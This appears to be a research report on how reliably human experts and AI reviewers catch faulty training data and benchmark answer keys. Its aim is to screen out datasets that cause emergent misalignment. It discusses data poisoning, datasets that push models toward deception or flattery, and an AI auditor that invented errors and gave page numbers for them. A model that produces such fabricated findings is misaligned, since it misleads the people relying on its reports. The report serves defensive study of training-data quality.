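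A list of what a complete text should contain can help if reviewers use it. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who received training and an online tool based on a standard checklist for reports of randomised trials detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. The study can't separate the effects of the tool and the training. Reminding people about a checklist seems to do little. Cochrane found that emails asking reviewers to check the checklist items probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were. In the code-review experiment, some participants didn't consult their checklist.

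For medical training data, reviewers could use such a list to check whether an answer says when to seek urgent care and mentions the dangerous conditions that fit the symptoms. If the correct answer about nosebleeds left out the advice to see a professional, its remaining statements would still be true, and a reviewer who checked only those statements would approve it.

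## Errors left in datasets that experts had checked

Audits of AI test sets show what errors remained in whole datasets after experts had approved them, while experiments with known errors show what a few reviewers miss under test conditions. A test set, or benchmark, is a collection of tasks with an answer key, used to measure what a model can do. If the key is wrong, correct answers lose marks, so publishers have good reason to look for errors before release. Auditors have since rechecked four well-known test sets and found faults in at least 16% of one and 42% of another.

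### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a problem in real open-source software and must change the code to fix it. The change must then pass tests that the model can't see. These tests come from the developers who originally fixed the problem, and some check for details that aren't in the description, so a working fix can still fail.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with 93 developers with Python experience to remove SWE-bench tasks that had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants to the project. Three developers then separately rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI admitted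 that the rule was probably overzealous, but expected the remaining tasks to be trustworthy.

Many of the remaining tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In most of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In others, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

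One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a function accepts. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function any other name fails immediately. The description and the tests each look reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to compare the names in both to see the fault.

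The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full set of 500. This is a minimum, because the auditors didn't examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Those tasks are less likely to have tests that reject good solutions, but some may have tests that accept bad ones. Others may be unfair tasks that o3 solved from memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked had been trained on some of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

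### Engineers and AI agents on SWE-bench Pro

After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder test set from the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. It doesn't describe how anyone checked the tasks before release, so the audit is weak evidence about expert screening, but it does show how far two careful audits of the same tasks can differ.

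An automated filter flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Five experienced engineers then reviewed each flagged task and formed their own judgment before reading the filter's analysis. Separately, AI agents that could run the code investigated the same tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken (34.1% of the set), and the researcher judged 200 (27.4%).

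The largest disagreement was about tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative. The engineers may also have been too ready to object, since they were reviewing tasks that a filter had already flagged as suspicious. Of these faults, weak tests are the most similar to bad training data, because they let a wrong answer count as right.

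Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about one person's audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That estimate wouldn't include tasks with weak tests, which are too easy rather than unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures fall to about 25% and 23% if tasks whose main fault was weak tests are excluded, so the audits largely agree.

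### A second review of FrontierMath that missed most errors

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors that needed correction in about 1 problem in 20.

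The estimate of FrontierMath's errors from a random sample was probably far too low, although a random sample is usually the best basis for such an estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). These 147 problems are the 42% in which the update addressed errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

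If the second reviewers in 2024 faced the same 42% error rate and applied the same standard, they found about 12% of the faulty problems (5 of every 42). Both conditions are uncertain, because Epoch added problems after 2024 and the 42% may include errors that the earlier reviewers would have thought too small to correct. But the second reviewers would have caught at least half of the errors only if the error rate in 2024 was 10% or lower.

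The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of this. A reviewer who would need days to solve a problem independently may follow the writer's solution instead, and make the same mistake. Few people are qualified to do better. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said that some of the hardest problems weren't in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

### Humanity's Last Exam and questions that models failed

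Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many academic subjects. Subject experts wrote the questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers with graduate-level training gave feedback on the rest, then the organisers and expert reviewers chose which to accept. The public could report errors after release.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own tools to audit the chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. For 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points), it found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the answer. According to FutureHouse, quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, this happened because the first reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full explanation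 if that would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

One question is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour and cites the official US standard for preparing sterile medicines. FutureHouse read the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit covers vials but not ampoules, whose contents should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. A pharmacist who had five minutes to check the original answer could easily accept it, because it is precise, cites the right document and gives a limit that appears in it.

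Requiring models to fail each question also increased the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. The models will contradict nearly all of those 50 keys, so nearly all of those questions pass the filter. If the models answer 90% of the other 950 questions correctly, only 95 of those pass. Wrong keys then make up about 34% of the accepted questions, compared with 5% of those submitted. Developers who select training examples that a model gets wrong will concentrate errors in the same way.

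The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. They argue that 18% is normal for material at this level, since doctors often disagree about complex questions. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule, though the two reviews also covered different questions. Both reviews measured whether experts agreed with the answers, so neither figure shows exactly how many answers were wrong.

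In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked all 2,500 questions in the exam, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by their own experts. They approved only 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, either because experts couldn't agree or because nobody on the project had the right knowledge.

Many revisions corrected only the explanation, so the 73% figure is not the share of answers that were wrong. Among biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage, 38.2% had a wrong answer and 66.4% had a faulty explanation. Explanations don't affect test scores, but a model trained on such material would learn from them as well as from the answers. A review form that offers only "approve" and "reject" would hide uncertain cases like the 689 questions here.

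Models scored much higher after the corrections. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on questions with a revised problem or answer. This suggests many of the corrections were right, but Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find the errors, so some of the improvement comes from how they chose the questions.

### Errors remaining and catch rate

These figures do not give a catch rate because they leave out the faulty items that the first reviewers removed. The same is true of the 6% of "flawless" ChatGPT answers that a second annotator rejected. Of the four datasets, only SWE-bench Verified has published figures that allow even a rough estimate of the catch rate.

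The developers' ratings removed about 1,160 of the 1,699 tasks, but nobody knows how many of the removed tasks were faulty. The table shows how the catch rate depends on that number. These rates are maximums because at least 82 faulty tasks remained, and they apply to three reviewers working under the one-objection rule, not to a single reviewer.

| Share of removed tasks that were really faulty | Faulty tasks removed | Faulty tasks left | Catch rate |
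|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,160 | at least 82 | at most 93% |
| Half | 580 | at least 82 | at most 88% |
| One in ten | 116 | at least 82 | at most 59% |

The last row is unlikely. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% in the original set. Models also did better on tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the removed tasks were unfair. The screening may therefore have caught most of the faulty tasks and still left a set in which one task in six was faulty, because there were so many to begin with. Poor reviewing can also leave a dataset with few errors. If 2% of a dataset is bad and reviewers miss half of the bad examples, only about 1% of what they approve will be bad. The share of errors left in a dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well it was reviewed.

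The audits also depended heavily on models disagreeing with the answer key or failing the tests. This method finds errors only if the models are good enough that their disagreement suggests a problem. When Epoch released FrontierMath, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so a wrong answer in the key would have been hard to notice. OpenAI notes that flaws in test sets have become easier to detect as models have improved. Even strong models won't reveal an error if they make the same mistake as the key, so all these audits may have missed some faults.

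The errors were also made by people trying to write correct answers, mostly to very hard questions. A doctor needs far less time to reject aspirin as a remedy for nosebleeds than a mathematician needs to check an answer to a research problem, so experts may leave fewer errors in ordinary medical advice. On the other hand, a language model that writes wrong advice on request can make every answer fluent and plausible. The percentages from these audits therefore can't be applied to the datasets that cause emergent misalignment.

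These cases show that a developer can't infer a low error rate from the number or seniority of the people who approved a dataset. FrontierMath shows that having other reviewers check a random sample isn't enough either, unless the developer also tests those reviewers with planted errors and adjusts the estimated error rate for what they miss.

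## How the set-up of the review changes the catch rate

The share of bad examples a reviewer catches can vary widely with working conditions. The developer planning a review decides who the reviewers are, what instructions, time, references and AI help they get, and how many people read each example. Some of these choices make reviewers better at telling good examples from bad, while others only make them more willing to flag, which raises both catches and false alarms.

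### Reviewers and their instructions

Even a senior programmer who believes that MD5 is safe will approve it, so reviewers should be chosen for their knowledge of the particular fault. For a mixed dataset, this means sorting the rows by subject and sending the drug questions to a pharmacist and the database code to someone who knows SQL injection. This takes up specialists' time. The usual mistake is to trust qualifications without testing the reviewers, even though the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers differed widely in how many planted errors they found.

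Reviewers also differ in how suspicious they are. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, people decided what to do with a mix of genuine and phishing emails. On average, they threw away 66% of the phishing emails and 22% of the genuine ones, which gives a d' of about 1.2. People who judged the phishing emails more accurately tended to judge the genuine ones less accurately (a correlation of −0.29). A developer who hires the applicants with the highest catch rates may therefore be choosing the most suspicious people rather than the best judges.

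Better instructions take almost no effort to provide. Telling programmers to look for security flaws raised their catch rate from 12% to 54%, a larger gain than any other change to a review in the studies described here. But instructions can be too narrow. Reviewers who look only for harmful content may miss false statements, and those who look only for security flaws may miss bad arithmetic.

### Time per example and fatigue

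Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of how extra time helps. It treats checking as a search for a fault that takes κ minutes to find on average. The chance of finding the fault within V minutes is then:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

In Lijo's worked example, κ is five minutes. The table applies that value to a dataset of 10,000 rows. The last column adds an assumption that isn't in the model, that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise 40% of the faults.

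| Minutes per row | Total hours | Catch rate if the reviewer can recognise every fault | Catch rate if the reviewer can recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 45% | 27% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 70% | 42% |
| 12 | 2,000 | 91% | 55% |

Each doubling of review time improves the catch rate by less than the one before, and the rate in the last column never exceeds 60%, however long the review. This could explain why OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on a piece of code and still missed bugs. However, the curve is an assumption taken from search theory, and nobody has fitted it to results from people reading training data.

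Reviewers often decide for themselves when to stop checking, and that decision depends partly on how common they expect faults to be. Lijo works out the best checking time for a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent against the harm from a missed fault. With κ at five minutes, a reviewer who thinks faults are ten times rarer than they are will spend about 11.5 minutes less on each item than one who knows the true rate. If they still check at all, they will miss ten times as many faults.

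Lijo tested how a stated error rate affects an AI reviewer that checks short briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave a rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none at the true rate. The experiment used one model and no human reviewers, but it gives a reason not to tell reviewers that a dataset is "already clean".

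Reviewers' attention also lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a target that was present 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare target to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A minimum time per row is unlikely to help, because it keeps the row on the screen without making anyone read it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to respond more slowly was one of several remedies that failed in earlier experiments.

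A developer can check for reviewer fatigue by spreading planted errors evenly over the working day and comparing the catch rate at different hours. With only a few planted errors per hour, it takes weeks of data or many reviewers to tell a real decline from chance.

### Reference answers and tools

A trusted source can help reviewers find faults faster. In Lijo's model, halving the average time to find a fault raises the catch rate at three minutes per row from 45% to 70%. A source can also make up for missing knowledge. A reviewer who doesn't know that aspirin thins the blood can still see that the advice to take it contradicts a first-aid manual. The transcriptionists who removed 91% of the serious errors from dictated notes had the best possible reference, a recording of what the doctor had said.

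References are hard to obtain. A developer who has a verified correct answer to every question can train on those answers and doesn't need the doubtful ones. References are therefore most useful when one source, such as a drug handbook or coding standard, covers many training examples. They help only if reviewers consult them.

Tools that run the code have a similar limit. They expose ordinary bugs, but a function with an SQL injection vulnerability will pass ordinary tests. Reviewers who see the tests pass may then trust the code more than they should.

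### Why reviewers miss rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using simulated airport baggage screening in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

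Experts show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a separate session, where half the scans showed cancer. They missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the hospital's radiologists had missed during routine screening.

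Rarity doesn't increase misses in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer abnormalities, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Faults that a reviewer recognises at a glance may also stay easy to catch when they are rare, so rarity would most affect faults of medium difficulty.

A particular kind of fault can also be rare in a dataset that has many faults overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare items were different objects, so some of the gap may be due to how visible each one was. Still, a reviewer who has found forty wrong drug doses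 may miss the one answer that leaves out a warning.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) extend the idea to cybersecurity in *Hacking The Human*. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies may also have been less vigilant because errors were rare, though that study had no comparison group with more errors. Reading also differs from searching an image, because a person who reads every sentence of a short answer can't overlook half of it, though they can still become slow to object. The effect probably carries over to training data, but its size there is unknown.

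Part of the effect is a change in willingness to flag. Rarity typically lowers both catches and false alarms, and people also stop searching sooner, as Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes. Take the earlier reviewer who catches 70% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the good rows, with a d' of about 1.81. Suppose that after hundreds of good rows this person becomes stricter about what counts as a fault, and the false-alarm rate falls to 2%. If ability stays the same:

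z(new catch rate) = d' + z(2%) = 1.81 − 2.05 = −0.25

That gives a catch rate of about 40%. In the dataset of 10,000 rows with 200 bad ones, the reviewer now misses 120 faults instead of 60. But overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 96.8%, because false alarms fall from 980 to 196. A manager who tracks only accuracy would think the reviewer had improved.

Telling reviewers to flag more freely could reverse this change. It wouldn't help with faults they miss by stopping early or losing concentration, because those misses lower d' itself.

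### Planting faults so that they seem less rare

Planted errors can make reviewers more alert as well as test them. Many countries require airport scanners to insert fake weapons into images of real bags and notify the operator afterwards, mainly for training and monitoring. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this practice also helps people find real targets.

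Participants looked for the letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after each response. Participants in this condition found more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the improvement came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

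The improvement depends on planting the right kind of fault, and the developer can plant only the faults it has thought of. When participants searched for either a T or an O and all the planted targets were one letter, they got no better at finding the other. In a medical dataset, planting dose errors might help reviewers find other wrong doses but not missing warnings.

Studies disagree about whether showing reviewers a larger share of positive cases increases false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform tried to identify cancerous cells. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images people saw had known answers, and people received immediate feedback on those. When 20% of the known images were cancerous,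 individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

The material may explain the difference. Anyone who looks straight at a T can tell it from an L, so encouraging people to search harder causes few false alarms. Blood cells can be ambiguous, and so can training answers. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

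The remedy also needs far more planted faults than a test does. Fifty are enough for a rough measurement, but in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, a quarter of all displays contained a target. To reach that share in the example dataset, the developer would have to add about 3,070 faulty rows, which would increase the reading by almost a third. Someone must write those rows and remove every one before training. The catch rate measured with these rows included would also overestimate the rate in a later review without them.

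As another remedy, Epping and colleagues asked people for a probability instead of a yes or no. They used the images with known answers to correct each person's estimates, then averaged the corrected estimates of nine people. The averages were still too low, since roughly three quarters of the images that averaged about 29% to 43% were cancerous. The researchers then corrected the averages in the same way. The resulting labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells with about 3% false alarms, while a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Getting nine opinions on every row is expensive, but a developer could use the same correction with fewer.

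A developer who only wants to decide whether to reject a dataset can use a method that takes less work. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the item that most resembled the target, instead of judging whether a target was present, and they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. Reviewers could similarly pick the most doubtful row in every batch of 50, which would leave an expert 200 rows to check out of 10,000. The expert would still be making yes-or-no decisions, though, and rarity increased misses again in a follow-up experiment that added such a decision.

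### Adding more reviewers

If each reviewer catches a share r of the faults and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of k reviewers catches a given fault is:

1 − (1 − r)^k

The same formula applies to false alarms. The table shows reviewers who each catch 30% of the faults and wrongly flag 10% of the good rows.

| Reviewers and rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
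| One | 30% | 10% |
| Two, either can flag a row | 51% | 19% |
| Three, any can flag a row | 66% | 27% |
| Three, majority decides | 22% | 3% |

Three reviewers using the "any" rule would catch about 131 real faults in the example dataset and raise about 2,660 false alarms. Deleting all the flagged rows would remove over a quarter of the good data, so the developer may want an expert to recheck those rows first.

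Majority voting works poorly for faults that most people miss, because adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Epping and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which 57 students sorted blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

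Shared blind spots can remove the benefit of the "any" rule too. Suppose that every reviewer sees the same 30% of the faults and none has the knowledge to see the rest. Three reviewers then catch no more than one does. Their false alarms may still be independent and grow to 27%, in which case the extra reviewers only make the result worse. In a less extreme case, every reviewer misses the same half of the faults and has a 60% chance of catching each of the others. One reviewer then catches 30% of all the faults, two catch 42% and three catch 47%, but no number of similar reviewers can pass 50%.

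In Lijo's model, two independent reviewers who spend three minutes each on a row catch exactly as many faults as one who spends six, so a second reviewer with the same knowledge adds no more than extra time for the first would. In practice, a second reviewer helps somewhat because their attention lapses at different moments, but the main reason to pay for one is that they know different things from the first.

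Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the effect of rarity on the catch rate, and another in which it didn't. In the second study, the two readers searched together. Reviewers of training data should therefore record their verdicts separately.

### What AI reviewers catch and wrongly flag

An AI reviewer can read every row at low cost, and current models can have very high catch rates. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had a correct design and a faulty one, and most of the faults were real mistakes by AI code generators. The models saw the specification and one design at a time, and couldn't run anything.

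Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. The table gives results for four models. The last two columns apply their rates to the example dataset, in which 200 of the 10,000 rows are bad, to show how much the false alarms would matter.

| Model | Faulty designs caught | Correct designs rejected | d' | Good rows flagged | Precision |
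|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 | 176 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 2.4 | 2,832 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.9 | 5,762 | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 0.9 | 4,038 | 4% |

GPT-4.1 has the highest catch rate of these four, but its d' is about the same as the invented human reviewer's. It caught nearly everything because it flagged more than half of what it reviewed. The best models were very good at telling flawed designs from sound ones. No human engineers reviewed the same designs, so the experiment can't show whether the models would do better.

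Requiring models to write their reasoning before giving a verdict raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false alarms. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because 93–94% of the designs received five identical verdicts. A vote between three models from different companies was only as accurate as the best single model. Combining verdicts helps only if the reviewers, whether models or people, make different mistakes.

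Using 42 designs, Mahmud also compared real mistakes with artificial ones made by changing a single operation, and found evidence that planted faults can be too easy to catch. Across all the models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones. A developer who tests an AI reviewer only with small edits to correct rows could therefore overestimate its catch rate.

These results come from short designs with exact specifications, and results on other tasks have been much worse. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 errors in single papers and 18 of 30 in two small batches. In a larger run of 48 papers, it found 4 of 144 and reported errors that weren't there, including a "telepathic squirrel". It gave page numbers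 and explanations for the invented errors, as it did for the real ones.

The number of papers per batch is unlikely to explain the collapse. The larger run consisted of six batches of eight papers, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. In the larger run, the model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open some. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they tested only one model, once in each condition. Whatever caused the collapse, their advice still applies that developers should give the model the text directly, keep batches small, and have a program check that each passage the model quotes appears in the source.

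AI reviewers may also have trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes with five kinds of remedy, including more votes and reworded prompts. Each changed the balance between catches and false alarms, but none made the judges reliable on individual notes. Human reviewers working with such a tool should pay particular attention to what an answer leaves out.

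### Combining people with AI reviewers

In the simplest arrangement, an AI reviewer flags rows and a person checks only those. If the AI performed as well on training data as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on hardware designs, the person would receive 369 rows instead of 10,000, and 193 of them would be bad. Faults would no longer be rare, which removes one reason people miss them. But a person who recognises 70% of the faults would confirm only 135 of the 193, so the pair would catch 68% of all the bad rows, less than the AI would alone. Nobody would check the seven bad rows the AI missed, and a weaker model could miss many more.

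If people read every row and also see the AI's verdicts, they may rely on those verdicts too much. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) summarises Ben Green's analysis of policies that require human oversight of algorithms. It reports that even experts overlook problems when an automated system raises no alert, and follow the system when it is wrong. AI critiques made reviews by OpenAI's contractors more thorough, but sometimes led the contractors to accept nonexistent problems as real.

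Lijo cites an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Compared with consultants who didn't have the AI, those who did finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may not have checked its work because participants in an experiment lose little by being wrong. Either could also affect paid reviewers who have thousands of rows to finish.

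As a precaution, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the AI's, as the engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro did. This loses most of the time the AI would save, but it lets the developer count how often reviewers change a correct verdict to a wrong one, which measures deference directly. If reviewers see the AI's verdict from the start, the developer can test for deference by planting faults that the AI is known to miss and mixing in good rows that it wrongly flags.

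### Forecasting what a dataset will do to a model

An AI reviewer can also read a whole dataset and predict whether training on it will misalign a model, which people who review one row at a time can't be expected to do. *Alignment Forecasting* tests this with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattering the user. Each question asks for the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour.

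Leading models did badly when simply asked to identify harmful cases. Their AUROC scores, which measure how well they ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. On a balanced set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time.

A structured method reached an AUROC of 0.80 and answered 69.7% of the balanced questions correctly. One model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly and how broadly those patterns push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these two ratings with how often that kind of misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs and how often the untrained model already shows it.

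The ratings also helped to find individual bad rows. The researchers mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 of flattering business advice and 250 coding answers that were deliberately worse than they could be. A classifier removed the bad rows more accurately when it received the forecast and its reasons, especially the poor coding answers, many of which it had missed without them. Human reviewers might also benefit from a report of the suspicious patterns in a dataset, although the researchers didn't test people. Half of the rows in this mixture were bad, so the result is weak evidence of how many false alarms the classifier would raise in a dataset where only 2% were bad.

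The benefit for trained models is less certain. Models trained on UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations, chose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests when the researchers first removed the rows that this method flagged. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

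## Estimating how much of the middle range a review would catch

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many faults human reviewers find in the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, so any estimate has to rely on catch rates from other tasks, such as doctors checking clinical notes and programmers reviewing code.

Two studies come close to a direct test. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, had three experts classify training examples about code, finance, health and law as correct, obviously incorrect or subtly incorrect. The experts agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.86. But the paper doesn't report how often each expert was right. Its limitations section also describes the correctness labels as OpenAI's, so it's unclear what the experts decided for themselves.

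*Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested people on poisoned training data, meaning data altered to change a model's behaviour, but it used images rather than text. When the attacker had changed an image's label, people recognised the altered examples far better than automatic methods did, though they still missed many. When the attacker had kept the label and changed the picture only slightly, people picked out clean images about as well as random selection would. A changed label is like a wrong answer, which a reader can compare with the question, while the slight picture changes are more like the "evil" number sequences, which contain nothing a reader could object to.

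A direct test on text would be feasible. Domingues and colleagues list 41 dataset files as causing emergent misalignment, and 30 of them contain both a good and a bad answer to the same prompts, which such a test needs. Reviewing 50 good and 50 bad rows from each of the 30 would take 150 hours at three minutes per row, the same amount of human work that Wen and colleagues used for their whole experiment on misleading answers.

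### Catch rates borrowed from other tasks

The table gives low, central and high estimates of one reviewer's catch rate for each of three kinds of fault. The estimates assume that a suitable expert reads the advice, programmers who know to look for security flaws read the code, and ordinary paid annotators read the persuasive falsehoods, which are wrong answers with convincing arguments or an authoritative tone.

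| Fault | Estimate | Catch rate | Evidence | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Low | 33% | Doctors editing AI-drafted replies corrected a third of the errors | None |
| | Central | 60% | Between the message study and MEDEC, where two doctors flagged 71% and 81% of faulty notes | Closer to MEDEC, because data reviewers also know to look for errors |
| | High | 80% | The better of the two MEDEC doctors | Rounded |
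| Insecure code | Low | 30% | 32% of programmers found an unchecked number after a warning | Rounded down, because a real reviewer doesn't know that a flaw is present |
| | Central | 50% | Programmers told to look for security flaws found 54% | Lowered slightly, because they were volunteers reviewing a single piece of code |
| | High | 80% | 81% found the SQL injection after a warning | Rounded |
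| Persuasive falsehoods | Low | 10% | Crowdworkers caught at most 9% of faulty texts with an authoritative tone | Rounded up |
| | Central | 30% | Readers caught 30% to 35% of wrong answers after RLHF, according to Wen and colleagues | Lower end, because OpenAI's labelers found only 27% of deliberate flaws in summaries |
| | High | 50% | Programmers caught 52% of wrong programs after RLHF in the same experiment | Rounded |

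The central estimates, which are judgments rather than averages, are that one suitable reviewer would catch half or slightly more of the wrong advice and insecure code in the middle range, and less than a third of the persuasive falsehoods.

The low figures are the better guide when faults are rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of rare faults. If crowdworkers rather than doctors check medical advice, the catch rate is probably lower still, closer to the figures for persuasive falsehoods. If nobody tells the programmers to think about security, the central figure for code should fall to about 12%, the rate among uninstructed reviewers.

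The results from Wen and colleagues suggest that rechecking only the verdicts reviewers were unsure about would be a poor way to find the falsehoods they missed. After the model was trained with RLHF, their annotators approved more wrong answers and were more confident when they did. The evidence is imperfect because the pay scheme discouraged annotators from answering "unsure".

The estimates also need a false-alarm rate, which is known less well. The two MEDEC doctors wrongly flagged about 22% and 28% of the correct notes, and the code-review experiments didn't measure false alarms. The calculations that follow use two invented reviewers. The thorough reviewer catches 75% of bad rows and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, much like the MEDEC doctors. The lenient reviewer catches 30% and wrongly flags 5%. They differ mainly in how readily they flag rows, though the thorough reviewer is also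 somewhat better at telling bad rows from good ones (a d' of about 1.5 compared with 1.1).

### Removing the flagged rows

Suppose that a dataset has N rows, of which a share p is bad. A reviewer with catch rate r and false-alarm rate f reads them all, and the developer deletes every flagged row. The number of bad rows left is Np(1 − r), and the number of good rows left is N(1 − p)(1 − f). N cancels out of the share that is still bad:

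bad share left = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

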